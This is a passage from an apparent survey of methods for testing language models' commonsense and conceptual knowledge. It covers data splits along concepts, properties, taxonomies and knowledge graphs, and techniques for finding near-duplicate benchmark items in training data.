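Labelled examples also show a model how the data set treats a property, such as how heavy something has to be to count as heavy. In the McRae data, one property is true of only three concepts and another of 302, and a model that has seen no labels for a property can't tell whether it is common or rare. Some properties are hard to predict even for someone who knows the objects well. Kteich, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modelling Commonsense Commonalities with Multi-Facet Concept Embeddings* that accordions, cars and escalators count as "fun" in this data set, but aeroplanes don't. A model can learn some of these labelling habits from 411 examples of things labelled as fun or not. The human expert presumably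 had no such training, so it is less surprising that BERT did better.

The number of different properties also matters. The two splits have equal numbers of training pairs, but the concept split has 411 different training concepts, while the property split has only 40 different training properties. In a bi-encoder, the copy of BERT that encodes properties therefore trains on only 40 phrases. On CSLB it trains on about 2,700, and BERT-base scores 34.1 on new properties, nearly four times the score for always answering yes.

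CSLB contains no false pairs, so Gajbhiye and colleagues made 20 for each true one by swapping in another property. They acknowledge that some of these would be true, and there could be many. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) used language models to check about 8,200 properties for every concept. This raised the average number of properties identified as true for each concept from the 20 or so that people had listed to about 700. At that rate, around one in twelve of the swapped pairs would be true. This would lower every model's score on CSLB, even that of a model with perfect knowledge.

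Some models failed to learn the task. RoBERTa-base has an F1 of 0.0 on the McRae double split, so it identified none of the true pairs. It scored only 41.0 even on the concept split, far below the nearest-neighbour baseline. We can infer something about the training run from a score like this, but very little about what RoBERTa had learned from text.

The follow-up study *What do Deck Chairs and Sun Hats Have in Common?* (Gajbhiye, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2023) used the same McRae property split to test joint models, which read the concept and the property together in one question. Without any extra pretraining, BERT-large scored 36.6 as a bi-encoder and 51.8 as a joint model. RoBERTa-large, which had scored 26.9 as a bi-encoder in the earlier study, reached 58.8, and DeBERTa-large, a newer model, reached 65.9. The near-chance scores of 2022 therefore came partly from the design of the bi-encoder,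 and these models could apply more knowledge to new properties than the first results suggested.

The fine-tuning labels don't cover the held-out property, so that knowledge must come from elsewhere, most obviously pretraining. Extra pretraining can undo the split by supplying the held-out properties. Kteich and colleagues trained a bi-encoder on 109,000 concept–property pairs from ChatGPT and more from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and reached 86.2 on the concept split, 65.9 on the property split and 67.0 on the double split. One of their prompts for collecting more ChatGPT data includes "used for cleaning" as an example, and "is used for cleaning" is one of the 50 McRae properties. The fine-tuning data still respects the split, but the score of 67.0 may partly reflect properties that the model was trained on shortly before fine-tuning.

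The baseline's failure on new properties is also limited evidence, because it rules out only one way of using answers about one property to predict another. Similar wording is a poor guide to whether two properties belong to the same things. The McRae list contains both "is usually hot" and "is usually cold", and embeddings tend to place such opposites close together because people use them in the same contexts. If the baseline copies the answer for "hot" when the question is about "cold", it will often be wrong. A model might still have a better method, such as learning from the training columns that things with one set of properties usually have another.

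### When similarity counts as generalisation

People also reason from apples to peaches. Psychologists call it category-based induction when someone learns that one kind of thing has a property and extends it to other kinds. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example, from 1990, in which people who hear that robins have sesamoid bones readily believe the same of sparrows but are much less sure about whales. According to one long-standing theory, people classify a new animal by comparing it with particular animals they remember, which is close to what the nearest-neighbour baseline does.

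Similarity affects people's judgements even when logic should settle the matter. If all birds have a property, for example, then robins and penguins both have it. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes a 1998 study by the psychologist Steven Sloman, who found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds.

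A model that extends "is eaten in summer" from pears to peaches can reasonably be said to have generalised, because it has given a right answer about a concept missing from its training set, on grounds that a sensible person might also use. As with the lexical split, the fair test depends on how the model will be used, and the concept split suits a catalogue in which similar products already have entries. Gajbhiye and colleagues object to a different claim, that the model has learned which things are eaten in summer. A model that only copies properties from similar concepts needs labelled neighbours for every property, and it fails whenever a property varies among things of the same general kind.

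Many properties cut across broad categories. Kteich and colleagues note that the embedding of "banana" is typically close to those of other fruits and far from those of other yellow things. In their test, a method gets ten concepts and has to find the three that share an unnamed property. Those three always come from different broad groups, and random guessing would find them once in 120 tries. Using ordinary similarity, their method found the right three 23% of the time for things that fly and 9% for dangerous things. Using several embeddings per concept, each covering a different aspect such as colour or purpose, raised this to 77% and 13%. Similarity can therefore be useful well beyond broad categories if it is measured on the right aspect, but "dangerous" remained very hard.

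Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether language models use similarity or category membership to judge if a category's property applies to a particular item. They invented the properties so that the models could not have read the answers anywhere. A typical question was whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. In half of the 4,032 pairs, the item belonged to the category. Half of the non-members were chosen for being similar to the category. By one of their measures, for example, a bee is more similar to "bird" than a penguin is.

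Across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the models' answers matched category membership in 79% to 90% of cases, where chance is 50%. The models were also more likely to say yes when the two concepts were more similar, with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 for a similarity measure based on human judgements (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). So the models used both category membership and similarity, much as people seem to, and similarity explained many of their errors.

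Sobotka and colleagues invented the concepts too, which let them control everything a model learned about them. They made up eight creatures or things with names like "bisder" and "ruper", arranged them in a small family tree, and gave those on the same branch shared properties. They then mixed sentences about them into the continued pretraining of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. One further property appeared in training for only one member of a pair. The models gave that property a higher probability for the other member than they gave to properties they had seen only with more distant concepts. This difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties.

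This is the peach effect in a controlled form, because a model could learn which made-up names belonged together only from the pattern of shared properties. The probability was even higher for facts stated in training, so a test that mixes those facts with close relatives combines two effects of different sizes.

Unexpectedly, larger models extended properties to related concepts less strongly than smaller models trained on the same data. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that large models memorise each fact so quickly that grouping the concepts helps less, and they found that larger models memorised faster. More general pretraining beforehand made models extend properties more strongly. The family tree was tiny and perfectly regular, and the largest model was small by the standards of late 2026, so it's unclear how far either trend continues.

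### Tests on newer models

Many recent tests skip fine-tuning. The model gets a question, such as whether an alligator has a given property, perhaps with two worked examples, but has no set of labelled neighbours to copy from. The three splits do not apply here because there are no fine-tuning concepts or properties to hold out.

The largest such test here is by Suresh and colleagues. At least five people judged each of 10,545 pairs of a concept and a property. They disagreed among themselves on about 40% of the pairs, so Suresh and colleagues scored the models only on the 6,122 pairs where everyone agreed. They reported a measure called d′:

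d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true pairs that the model accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false pairs that it accepts. The function z converts a share into its distance from 50% on a bell curve. A model that cannot tell true from false has a d′ of 0. In the best method, an older open model, Flan-T5 XXL, answered first, and GPT-4o then checked every yes. This method's d′ was above 3. A model that accepts about 93% of true pairs and 7% of false ones has a d′ of about 3.

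This is far better than models of BERT's generation scored on new properties, and it came without any task training. However, d′ and F1 are not on the same scale, and the questions were easier in two ways. Suresh and colleagues removed every pair on which people disagreed, while Forbes and colleagues kept those with a two-to-one majority. Suresh and colleagues also drew their pairs at random, and many random pairs are obviously false, such as an alligator having wheels. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind the models of late 2026, so the result is a lower limit on what current models can do.

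*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) also compares language models with the McRae norms. It has a model assign probabilities to two sentences about a concept that differ only in the property, then compares the model's preferences with how many of 30 people listed each property. Agreement was strong for some pairs of properties and weaker for others, which a single average would hide. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared three frontier models with people on 293 abstract nouns and found that the models produced a different mix of properties.

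None of these tests was designed to make similarity misleading. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (2025) comes closer, because it uses phrases whose properties can differ from those of their parts. A peeled apple is very similar to an apple, but a model that inferred its colour from the apple's would get it wrong. GPT-4o was right 82.6% of the time about whether a phrase had a given property. It scored only 56.4%, compared with 81% for people, when classifying the property as new to the combination, carried over from one of the parts, cancelled by the combination or unrelated to it.

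## Splitting along a concept hierarchy or a knowledge graph

Even when no concept name appears in both the training and test sets, the training data can still contain the answers to test questions. Suppose "horse" is in the training set and "mammal" is in the test set. A model trained on the sentence "Horses feed their young on milk" could infer that mammals probably do too. To remove this overlap, researchers need a record of how the concepts are related.

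### Holding out whole branches

A taxonomy is a tree of concepts, with broad ones above narrower ones, such as animal, mammal and horse. Properties pass down the tree by logic, so a training fact about all mammals answers a test question about horses. Inferring upward is riskier, because horses have hooves and most mammals don't. Facts also spread sideways, from horses to cows, as they did between the invented creatures in the experiment by Sobotka and colleagues.

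In the same experiment, Sobotka and colleagues took each model's internal representations of the creatures' names and repeatedly grouped the most similar ones. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the groups matched the invented family tree exactly after training, but not before.

A researcher can hold out branches by choosing a level of the tree and assigning each concept at that level, with everything below it, to either training or test. If "animal" is one branch, mammals, horses and cows all go into the same set. Splitting at a lower level, such as mammals, birds and fish, gives the training set more variety, but a model trained on birds can then learn that animals with lungs breathe air and apply this to the held-out mammals.

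Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, cut at the very top. They built a tree of 446 concepts from DBpedia and Wikidata, two public databases of facts about named things. It has 23 top-level branches:

| Use | Top-level branches | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 11: organisation, name, award, means of transport, colour, language, person, holiday, work, currency, ethnic group | 248 |
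| Test | 12: anatomical structure, species, food, event, time period, chemical substance, place, device, disease, activity, biomolecule, sports season | 198 |

Even this split doesn't fully separate the training and test concepts. DBpedia treats a person as a kind of animal, but Peng and colleagues made "person" a separate branch because that is more convenient for most uses. As a result, people are in the training data and animals are in the test data, although the two share many properties.

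The benchmark has three tasks:

| Task | Example | Right answer | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgement | Which of 21 named things is most like Inter Milan? | Pohang Steelers, another football club (the city of Milan is a wrong option) | 4.8% | 79.5% |
| Property judgement | Mammals raise their young on milk. | True | 50.0% | 91.4% |
| Choosing a concept in context | Dolly is running on the grassland. Is Dolly a horse, a mammal or an animal? | Animal, since the sentence supports nothing narrower | 27.7% | 85.6% |

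### With and without shared concepts

To measure what the split does, Peng and colleagues randomly redivided the same data into training, validation and test sets of the original sizes, so that concepts could appear on both sides. They then trained models in two ways. Linear probing leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its output, while fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. These are the accuracies for BERT-base, with an untrained version for comparison:

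| BERT-base, accuracy (%) | Similarity | Property | Concept in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, original test set | 20.3 | 49.4 | 37.6 |
| Linear probing, concepts shared | 20.0 | 64.1 | 46.5 |
| Linear probing, branches held out | 16.1 | 61.6 | 34.3 |
| Fine-tuning, concepts shared | 63.4 | 75.4 | 65.4 |
| Fine-tuning, branches held out | 27.3 | 68.1 | 49.5 |

With linear probing, holding out the branches lowers the score by 12.2 points on choosing a concept in context and by only 3.9 on similarity. With fine-tuning, the similarity score falls by 36.1 points, the largest drop of all. A model that can adjust all its parameters has far more room to learn which things belong together, so a study that used only linear probing would have missed most of the effect.

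Equal set sizes rule out the amount of training data as an explanation, but the two test sets contain different questions. The redivided one includes questions about organisations and people, which may be easier for BERT than questions about biomolecules. The linear probing scores suggest that this matters little for similarity, since they differ by only 3.9 points between the two test sets.

Under the random division, training and test questions share named things as well as concepts. The similarity questions cover 174 concepts, with 50 named things and about 55 questions per concept. Each question pairs two things of the same concept, so each thing is in the matching pair of about two questions on average. A model may be tested on a question about Inter Milan after training on one in which Inter Milan was the right answer. The 36 points therefore measure the combined effect of shared concepts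 and shared names.

Overlap also changed which model scored highest. Of the six models Peng and colleagues fine-tuned, T5-base came fourth on similarity when the training and test data shared concepts, with 50.6%, and RoBERTa-base came second with 61.0%. With the branches held out, T5-base came first with 27.9%, and RoBERTa-base fell to 22.3%.

A low score on held-out branches doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. On similarity and choosing a concept in context, the linear probe did worse than BERT with no training on the task. Peng and colleagues suspect that the probe learned shallow patterns in the training branches that didn't hold in the test branches.

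Peng and colleagues also tested questions that share a word with their own right answer, such as Stanford University and University of California. This test is easy to confuse with the separate test of shared concepts. Without any training on the task, BERT got 68.9% of 688 such similarity questions right, compared with 20.3% of the benchmark's own questions. The clue is inside the test question, so no split of the data would remove it. They left all such questions out of the benchmark.

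The property task also tests whether a model uses the tree. For 102 chains of concepts, such as horse, mammal and animal, a model got credit only if it judged a property correctly at every level. Fine-tuned BERT was right on 23.2% of the chains, and people on 91.2%. Random guessing gives 7.2%, which implies nearly four statements per chain. A model that judged each statement separately, with BERT's usual accuracy of 68.1%, would get about 23% of such chains right. So there is no sign that BERT used the tree to keep its answers consistent.

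These scores are out of date. Even among the models of the time, the largest T5 (11 billion parameters) scored 43.7% on similarity with the branches held out, 16 points above T5-base.

### When the model already knows the tree

A newer experiment shows how much a model can already know about a branch that researchers have held out of training. Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected a language model to an image encoder, a program that turns a picture into lists of numbers. They kept both fixed and trained only a small network between them, using questions such as whether a picture contains a koala. The main image encoder had learned from pictures alone, so any knowledge of how words relate had to come from the language model.

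The pictures covered 1,216 narrow categories, such as crow and parrot, grouped under 53 broader ones, such as bird. Xu and colleagues removed the broader labels from training in two ways. In one, they removed individual links between narrow and broader categories, so that crows might still be labelled "bird" while parrots no longer were. In the other, they removed every positive example of a broader category.

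Even when training included none of the 53 broader labels, models built on Qwen3, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, did better than chance when asked whether a new picture contained a bird. When Xu and colleagues replaced the language model's learned parameters with random ones, performance fell close to chance. The language model had learned in pretraining that crows are birds, and leaving the word "bird" out of the training questions did not remove that knowledge.

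The models did more than apply a rule that crows are birds. Xu and colleagues shuffled the labels across categories, so that "crow" might go with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. The models learned these labels but fell to chance on the broader categories. Shuffling labels only among birds made almost no difference. Visual similarity among the things under a broader label helped the models, even though no broader label had appeared in training.

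A researcher's taxonomy may also differ from the model's. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one grouping of their creatures and then on a conflicting one. These models learned the new grouping less well than models that had never learned the old one. In another test, repeated examples in the prompt made 1-billion-parameter models follow a different grouping from the one in their training. A model may therefore treat concepts from separate Wikidata branches as closely related, and worked examples in a test prompt can change which concepts it relates.

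### Facts that reword other facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (egg, is a, food). A random or careless split can put a fact in the test set and a rewording of it in the training set.

This happened with a test built from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. Small models trained on 100,000 facts, then judged whether other facts were true. The true test facts were those with the highest confidence scores in ConceptNet. Jastrzębski, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*, had people compare each test fact with the five most similar training facts. They did the same for randomly chosen ConceptNet facts and for candidate facts a program had extracted from Wikipedia.

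| Source of the test facts | Minor rewording of a training fact | No directly related training fact |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet, highest confidence | 87% | 2% |
| ConceptNet, random choice | 31% | 29% |
| Wikipedia | 19% | 44% |

The test set contained (egg, is a, food), and the training set contained (egg, is a, type of food). In about a quarter of the reworded cases, the relation differed too. For example, the test set had (window, made of, glass) and the training set had (window, has property, make of glass). Choosing the most reliable facts produced far more overlap than choosing at random, probably because many contributors enter the facts that everyone agrees on, each in slightly different words.

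Jastrzębski and colleagues then measured how far each test fact was from the training set. To compare a test fact with a training fact, they added the distance between the embeddings of the two subjects to the distance between those of the two objects. They divided the test facts into thirds by distance and compared three models. The first is a small neural network. The second, the pairwise model, scores how well the subject, relation and object fit together, two at a time. The third leaves out the comparison between subject and object, so it can learn that "egg" and "food" each suit the relation "is a", but not that they suit each other.

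| F1 | All test facts | Closest third | Middle third | Farthest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.892 | 0.950 | 0.920 | 0.720 |
| Pairwise model | 0.890 | 0.922 | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| No subject–object comparison | 0.794 | 0.911 | 0.839 | 0.574 |

The neural network and the pairwise model score equally on the full set of facts, but the pairwise model leads by 10 points on the facts least like the training data. The model that can't compare subject with object still scores 0.911 on the third of facts most like the training data, much as the linear classifiers for hypernymy did well by judging each word separately.

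The distance measure is rough, and its correlation with people's judgements of novelty was only 0.22 to 0.47. Some of the fall in F1 may also come from a change in the mix of true and false facts. The false facts contain randomly swapped parts, so the farthest third probably has more of them, and F1 tends to be lower when true facts are rarer. The gap between two models on the same third is therefore better evidence than the fall from one third to the next.

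Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, tried a method with no ConceptNet training at all. It turns each triple into a sentence, such as one about finding a ferret in a pet store, and uses BERT to calculate

score = log p(object | subject, relation) − log p(object | relation)

The score is high if "pet store" becomes much more probable when BERT is given the word "ferret". The full method gives the first term extra weight and averages this score with one that predicts the subject from the object. On the ConceptNet test, this untrained method had an F1 of 0.788, well below the neural network's 0.892. But people also rated the 100 Wikipedia facts that each method ranked highest, on a scale from 0 to 4. The untrained method's facts averaged 3.00, while the trained methods' facts averaged 2.50 to 2.61.

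One would expect this reversal if overlap had raised the trained models' ConceptNet scores, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Feldman and colleagues used a smaller pool of Wikipedia facts and different raters. They also set the extra weight to the value that gave the best-rated facts, which favours their method.

A more direct test is to change the overlap and measure how the score changes. Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, to supply the missing object of a fact. For example, given going to a concert as the subject and "motivated by goal" as the relation, the model should produce "listen to music". They used ConceptNet and two other knowledge graphs, and ensured that no subject in the test set appeared in training.

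The training and test sets still had objects in common. Wang and colleagues removed every training fact whose object also occurred in the test set, then put back none, a quarter, half or all of them. They scored the test facts in two groups, according to whether the object had occurred in the full training set. With the full training set, the model did much better on facts with seen objects. Its score on those facts fell as they put back fewer training facts, while its score on facts with unseen objects stayed about the same.

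This is good evidence because the score on unseen objects stayed steady. Removing facts also shrinks the training set, but if that had caused the fall, both groups' scores should have dropped. The model had learned to attach new subjects to objects it knew from training. Some of what it learned may have been phrasing, though. The scoring method, METEOR, compares the words of the model's answer with those of the reference answers, so a model that has seen "listen to music" as an object has an advantage over one that gives a reasonable answer in other words.

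### When overlap lowers the score

Overlap helped, or seems to have helped, in all these cases, but it hurt in *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), a set of 12,247 multiple-choice questions. The team started from a ConceptNet concept such as "river" and three others with the same relation to it, here "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". For each of these three, workers wrote a question about the river with that concept as the only right answer. They then added two more wrong options to each question. The questions below are paraphrases.

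| Question | Options | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where on a river could an upright cup catch water? | waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble, mountain | waterfall |
| Where could someone watch a river's water fall and stay dry? | waterfall, bridge, valley, stream, bottom | bridge |
| Where is a person who crosses a river and gets only their feet wet? | waterfall, bridge, valley, bank, island | valley |

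Suppose a random split puts the waterfall and bridge questions in training and the valley question in the test. A model that has memorised links from "river" to "waterfall" and "bridge" will find both among the valley question's options, where both are wrong. If it always follows such a link, it will always get this question wrong, while random guessing would be right one time in five. If the split instead keeps all the river questions on one side, the model won't have memorised links from training that lead it to a wrong answer in this way.

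Talmor and colleagues tried both splits. The table gives the accuracies they reported for the two strongest models, BERT-large and OpenAI's first GPT, and averages for the other models, calculated from their results.

| Accuracy (%) | Random split | No shared question concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 55.9 | 63.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT | 45.5 | 55.5 | +10.0 |
| Average of ten trained models | 33.7 | 39.3 | +5.6 |
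| Average of four untrained models | 25.7 | 25.6 | −0.1 |
| Average of the ten trained models, with random wrong options | 75.9 | 76.7 | +0.8 |

All ten trained models did better when the test shared no question concepts with the training set. Talmor and colleagues suggest that networks memorise links between a question concept and an answer, which causes errors when the same concept appears in the test with a different answer.

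The untrained models support this explanation, because they score about the same on both test sets. So does the last row of the table. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the carefully chosen wrong options with random concepts, a model could no longer wrongly choose "waterfall" or "bridge", and the difference nearly disappeared. BERT-large scored close to the maximum with the random options, which could hide a difference, but most of the ten models still scored below 80%.

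Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* that only 15.78% of the pairs of question concept and right answer in the test data also occur in the training data.

A simple formula shows when overlap helps and when it hurts. Suppose a model follows a memorised association on a share s of the test items. The association is right on a share q of those items, and the model would otherwise have got a share a of them right. Then:

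change in accuracy = s × (q − a)

For example, a model might follow such associations on 40% of the items, and would otherwise get 60% of those items right. Its score rises by 12 points if the associations are right 90% of the time, and falls by 16 points if they are right 20% of the time. The reworded ConceptNet facts are like the first case, and the river questions are like the second. The formula also means that the same overlap can help a weak model and hurt a strong one, because a, the accuracy without the associations, is higher for the strong model.

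In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) report a related kind of interference. They took facts about real concepts from ConceptNet and gave the concepts invented names, so that the models could not already know them. They trained the models on each concept together with 100 others, then measured the probability that the models gave to the right answers about it. The probability was 57.5% when the other concepts were closely related, 67.2% when moderately related and 75.9% when weakly related.

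The training data contained the facts about the concept itself, though in different words from the test. The experiment therefore measures how well a model learns stated facts, not whether it can infer new ones. Relatedness hurt in this experiment but helped in that of Sobotka and colleagues, where a related creature made the right property more probable. Their related creatures shared properties by design, whereas related concepts in ConceptNet often come with different facts, which may be enough to explain the opposite results. Yao and colleagues' models were also small, with at most about 1 billion parameters.

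Researchers therefore have to measure the direction of the bias for each data set and model. As with a lexical split, it helps to use training sets of equal size and to score an untrained model on both test sets. Researchers can also count how often a shared concept has the same answer in training and test, which requires no training. Talmor and colleagues made the random split the main version of CommonsenseQA because it was harder. Separating the concepts gave the higher score, 63.6%, so anyone who assumed that this was the stricter test would have reported the higher score as the more cautious one.

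## Searching the training data for near-duplicates of test items

The splits described so far are for people who build their own data sets. A researcher who has a finished benchmark and a separate training set can't redivide them, but can search the training data for near-duplicates of each test item. Developers usually begin by looking for shared wording, which takes little computation. Slower methods can recognise the same content in different words.

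### Shared word sequences

The basic search flags any training text that shares an n-gram, a run of n consecutive words, with the benchmark. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* that GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's developers for shared runs of 50 characters.

Developers adjust this search in various ways. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open pretraining data set, describes converting everything to lower case and dropping common words such as "the", so that small edits don't hide a match. The filter in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model with public training data, saves time by checking only at regular intervals within each document. When it finds a match, it also compares the text on either side, and removes the document if enough of that matches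 too.

In one question from GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the model has to work out her daily income. If a web page reproduces this question, a search for shared runs of 10 or 13 words will find it. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the question, so that the ducks "produce" eggs and Janet "consumes" three. The two versions share no run longer than four words, so the search misses the pair.

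Shared wording can also be accidental. Yang and colleagues show two questions about different algebra theorems with the same four options, from "True, True" to "False, True". A search for shared 10-word sequences flags them as a match. The filter in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) ignores a list of common phrases that includes this set of options.

### Word sets and program structure

Comparing sets of words makes their order irrelevant. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words found in both texts divided by the number found in either:

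J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair of texts in full would take too long, so a method called MinHash compares short summaries instead. A hash function gives each word a fixed number that looks random, and the program records the smallest number in each text. Each distinct word in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two records match only if that word is in both texts. The chance of a match is therefore J, the share of these distinct words that appear in both texts. The share of matches over 100 different hash functions is a good estimate of J.

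Comparing word sets can match texts that have the same sentences in a different order, but not texts with many new words. For example, Yang and colleagues found a test question that asks how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training question that asks how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. In their original wording, the two questions share five of 13 distinct words, so J is 0.38, which is below a typical threshold of 0.8.

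To find duplicated programs, *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (Hernández López, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the names and constants in two pieces of code. This can catch a copy with a few lines added or removed. It works poorly when someone has renamed everything, and it isn't meant to find programs that do the same job in a different way.

Two pairs of programs in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) show what each kind of comparison can miss. In the first pair, the test solution finds the fewest square numbers that add up to n. The training data contains almost the same program, but with most of its lines turned into comments, which a computer ignores. Counting the commented text, the two share eight of their ten names and constants, so J is 0.8. In the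 second pair, the test solution checks whether all the items in a list are different. Its match in the training data has the same structure, but the function is named "is_simple" and the list "graph". The two share only two of ten names and constants, so a word-set search would miss the pair.

Riddell and colleagues therefore used two measures. The first was edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They slid each test solution along the training data one character at a time and kept the 500 closest matches. They then compared the structure of those 500 with a tool that teachers use to detect plagiarism, and took the higher of the two scores:

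| Pair (scores out of 100) | Edit-distance score | Structure score |
|---|---|---|
| Commented-out copy | 91 | 0 |
| Copy with new names | 79 | 93 |

They chose 500 partly because, when they looked at the matches, nearly all were irrelevant by that point. In the Stack, a large collection of public code, they found perfect matches on at least one of the two measures for 20.8% of the solutions in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The Stack's developers had already removed text that matched MBPP.

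### Embedding similarity

An embedding search can find paraphrases that share few words with the test item. It computes an embedding for every training text and test item, then keeps the pairs with the highest cosine similarity, either all pairs above a threshold or a fixed number for each test item.

Yang and colleagues tested this and other methods on pairs of exam questions. In each test, half of the 200 pairs were duplicates and half were random. These are the F1 scores for questions about US history, where random guessing scores 0.5:

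| Method | Exact copies | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-word runs | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings from a question-answering model | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings from a multilingual model | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 as judge | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The first embedding model missed every translation. The second found nearly all the translations but few of the English paraphrases, although it did well on both for sociology questions. Researchers therefore need to test a search on the benchmark in question.

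The similarity threshold is also hard to set. Yang and colleagues used 0.5, but the right value depends on the subject, because algebra questions resemble one another far more than sociology questions do. A threshold of 0.8 suits algebra but would miss many reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

High F1 scores on these pairs are also weak evidence of precision in a real search, because half of the test pairs were duplicates, whereas real duplicates are rare. In a training set of a million texts, a method that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated texts would flag about 10,000 of them for each test item.

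Many of these false alarms will be on the same topic as the test item. For example, one test question is about who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government, and the closest training question is about who heads the executive branch of "the government". The answer to the first is the state's governor, while the answer to the second is presumably the president.

### A language model as judge

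Yang and colleagues added a second stage to handle such cases. For each test item, they retrieved the training texts with the most similar embeddings and asked GPT-4 whether each was a rewording of the item. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an earlier language model, they found rewordings of 21 of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark. One was a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n using a loop, where the benchmark's solution uses a single line. This can happen without anyone copying a benchmark, because a model that writes thousands of simple exercises will sometimes write one that is already in a benchmark.

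The judge can only identify duplicates among the pairs that the first stage retrieves. Yang and colleagues retrieved only the closest CodeAlpaca text for each test item, so they would have missed a duplicate that ranked second.

Some developers now use this method routinely. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter for fine-tuning data that picks candidates with two similarity measures, then has a language model check each one. The filter removed 20,671 training examples, about 0.09% of the total, which matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

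### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues used the same two stages on far more text than earlier studies. They took 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its fine-tuning data, about 260 GB in total. For each test item, they ranked the texts in each of five training sets by cosine similarity and kept the top 0.1%. From these, they gave Gemini 3 Flash either the closest 100 or a random 100 to judge. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, then checked every pair that Flash had marked as a duplicate.

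One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, for example by turning [1, [2, 3], [[4], 5]] into [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. The benchmark's solution keeps a list of unfinished parts and works through them one by one. The training data contains a function that flattens a nested list by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have little text in common, but a model that has learned the training version can solve the test problem.

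Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate among the closest 100 texts per training set. So did 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a site for programming competitions. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data, an error that Olmo 3's developers have since fixed. By contrast, the murder mysteries in MuSR had no duplicates, and the highest similarity was about 0.4.

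Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the confirmed pairs for the two programming benchmarks:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's (13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash with 13-word runs | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

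These filters would probably do better on raw data. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered at least part of the training data, so many of the easiest matches were gone before the search began. The filters also detect copied wording, which most of the confirmed pairs don't have. The table is good evidence that a training set can pass a standard filter and still contain duplicates, but it doesn't show that the filters fail to detect copied wording, which is what they were built to do.

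### Errors in the search

Spiesberger and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the pairs they examined with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8. In one close pair that wasn't a duplicate, the training problem was to determine whether any three sticks form a triangle, while the test problem was to determine whether six sticks from a given range can form two triangles.

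Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs in which both problems set the same task. It did worse when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly counted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates. The samples were small. The 30.4% figure comes from seven of 23 pairs, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 51%.

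The number of texts checked per item matters a great deal. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, compared with 75.9% when the search went 100 deep. Embeddings often rank texts on the same topic above a real duplicate, so a deeper search finds duplicates that a shallow one misses. If each of k texts has a chance r of being a duplicate, independently of the others, then

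chance of at least one duplicate = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

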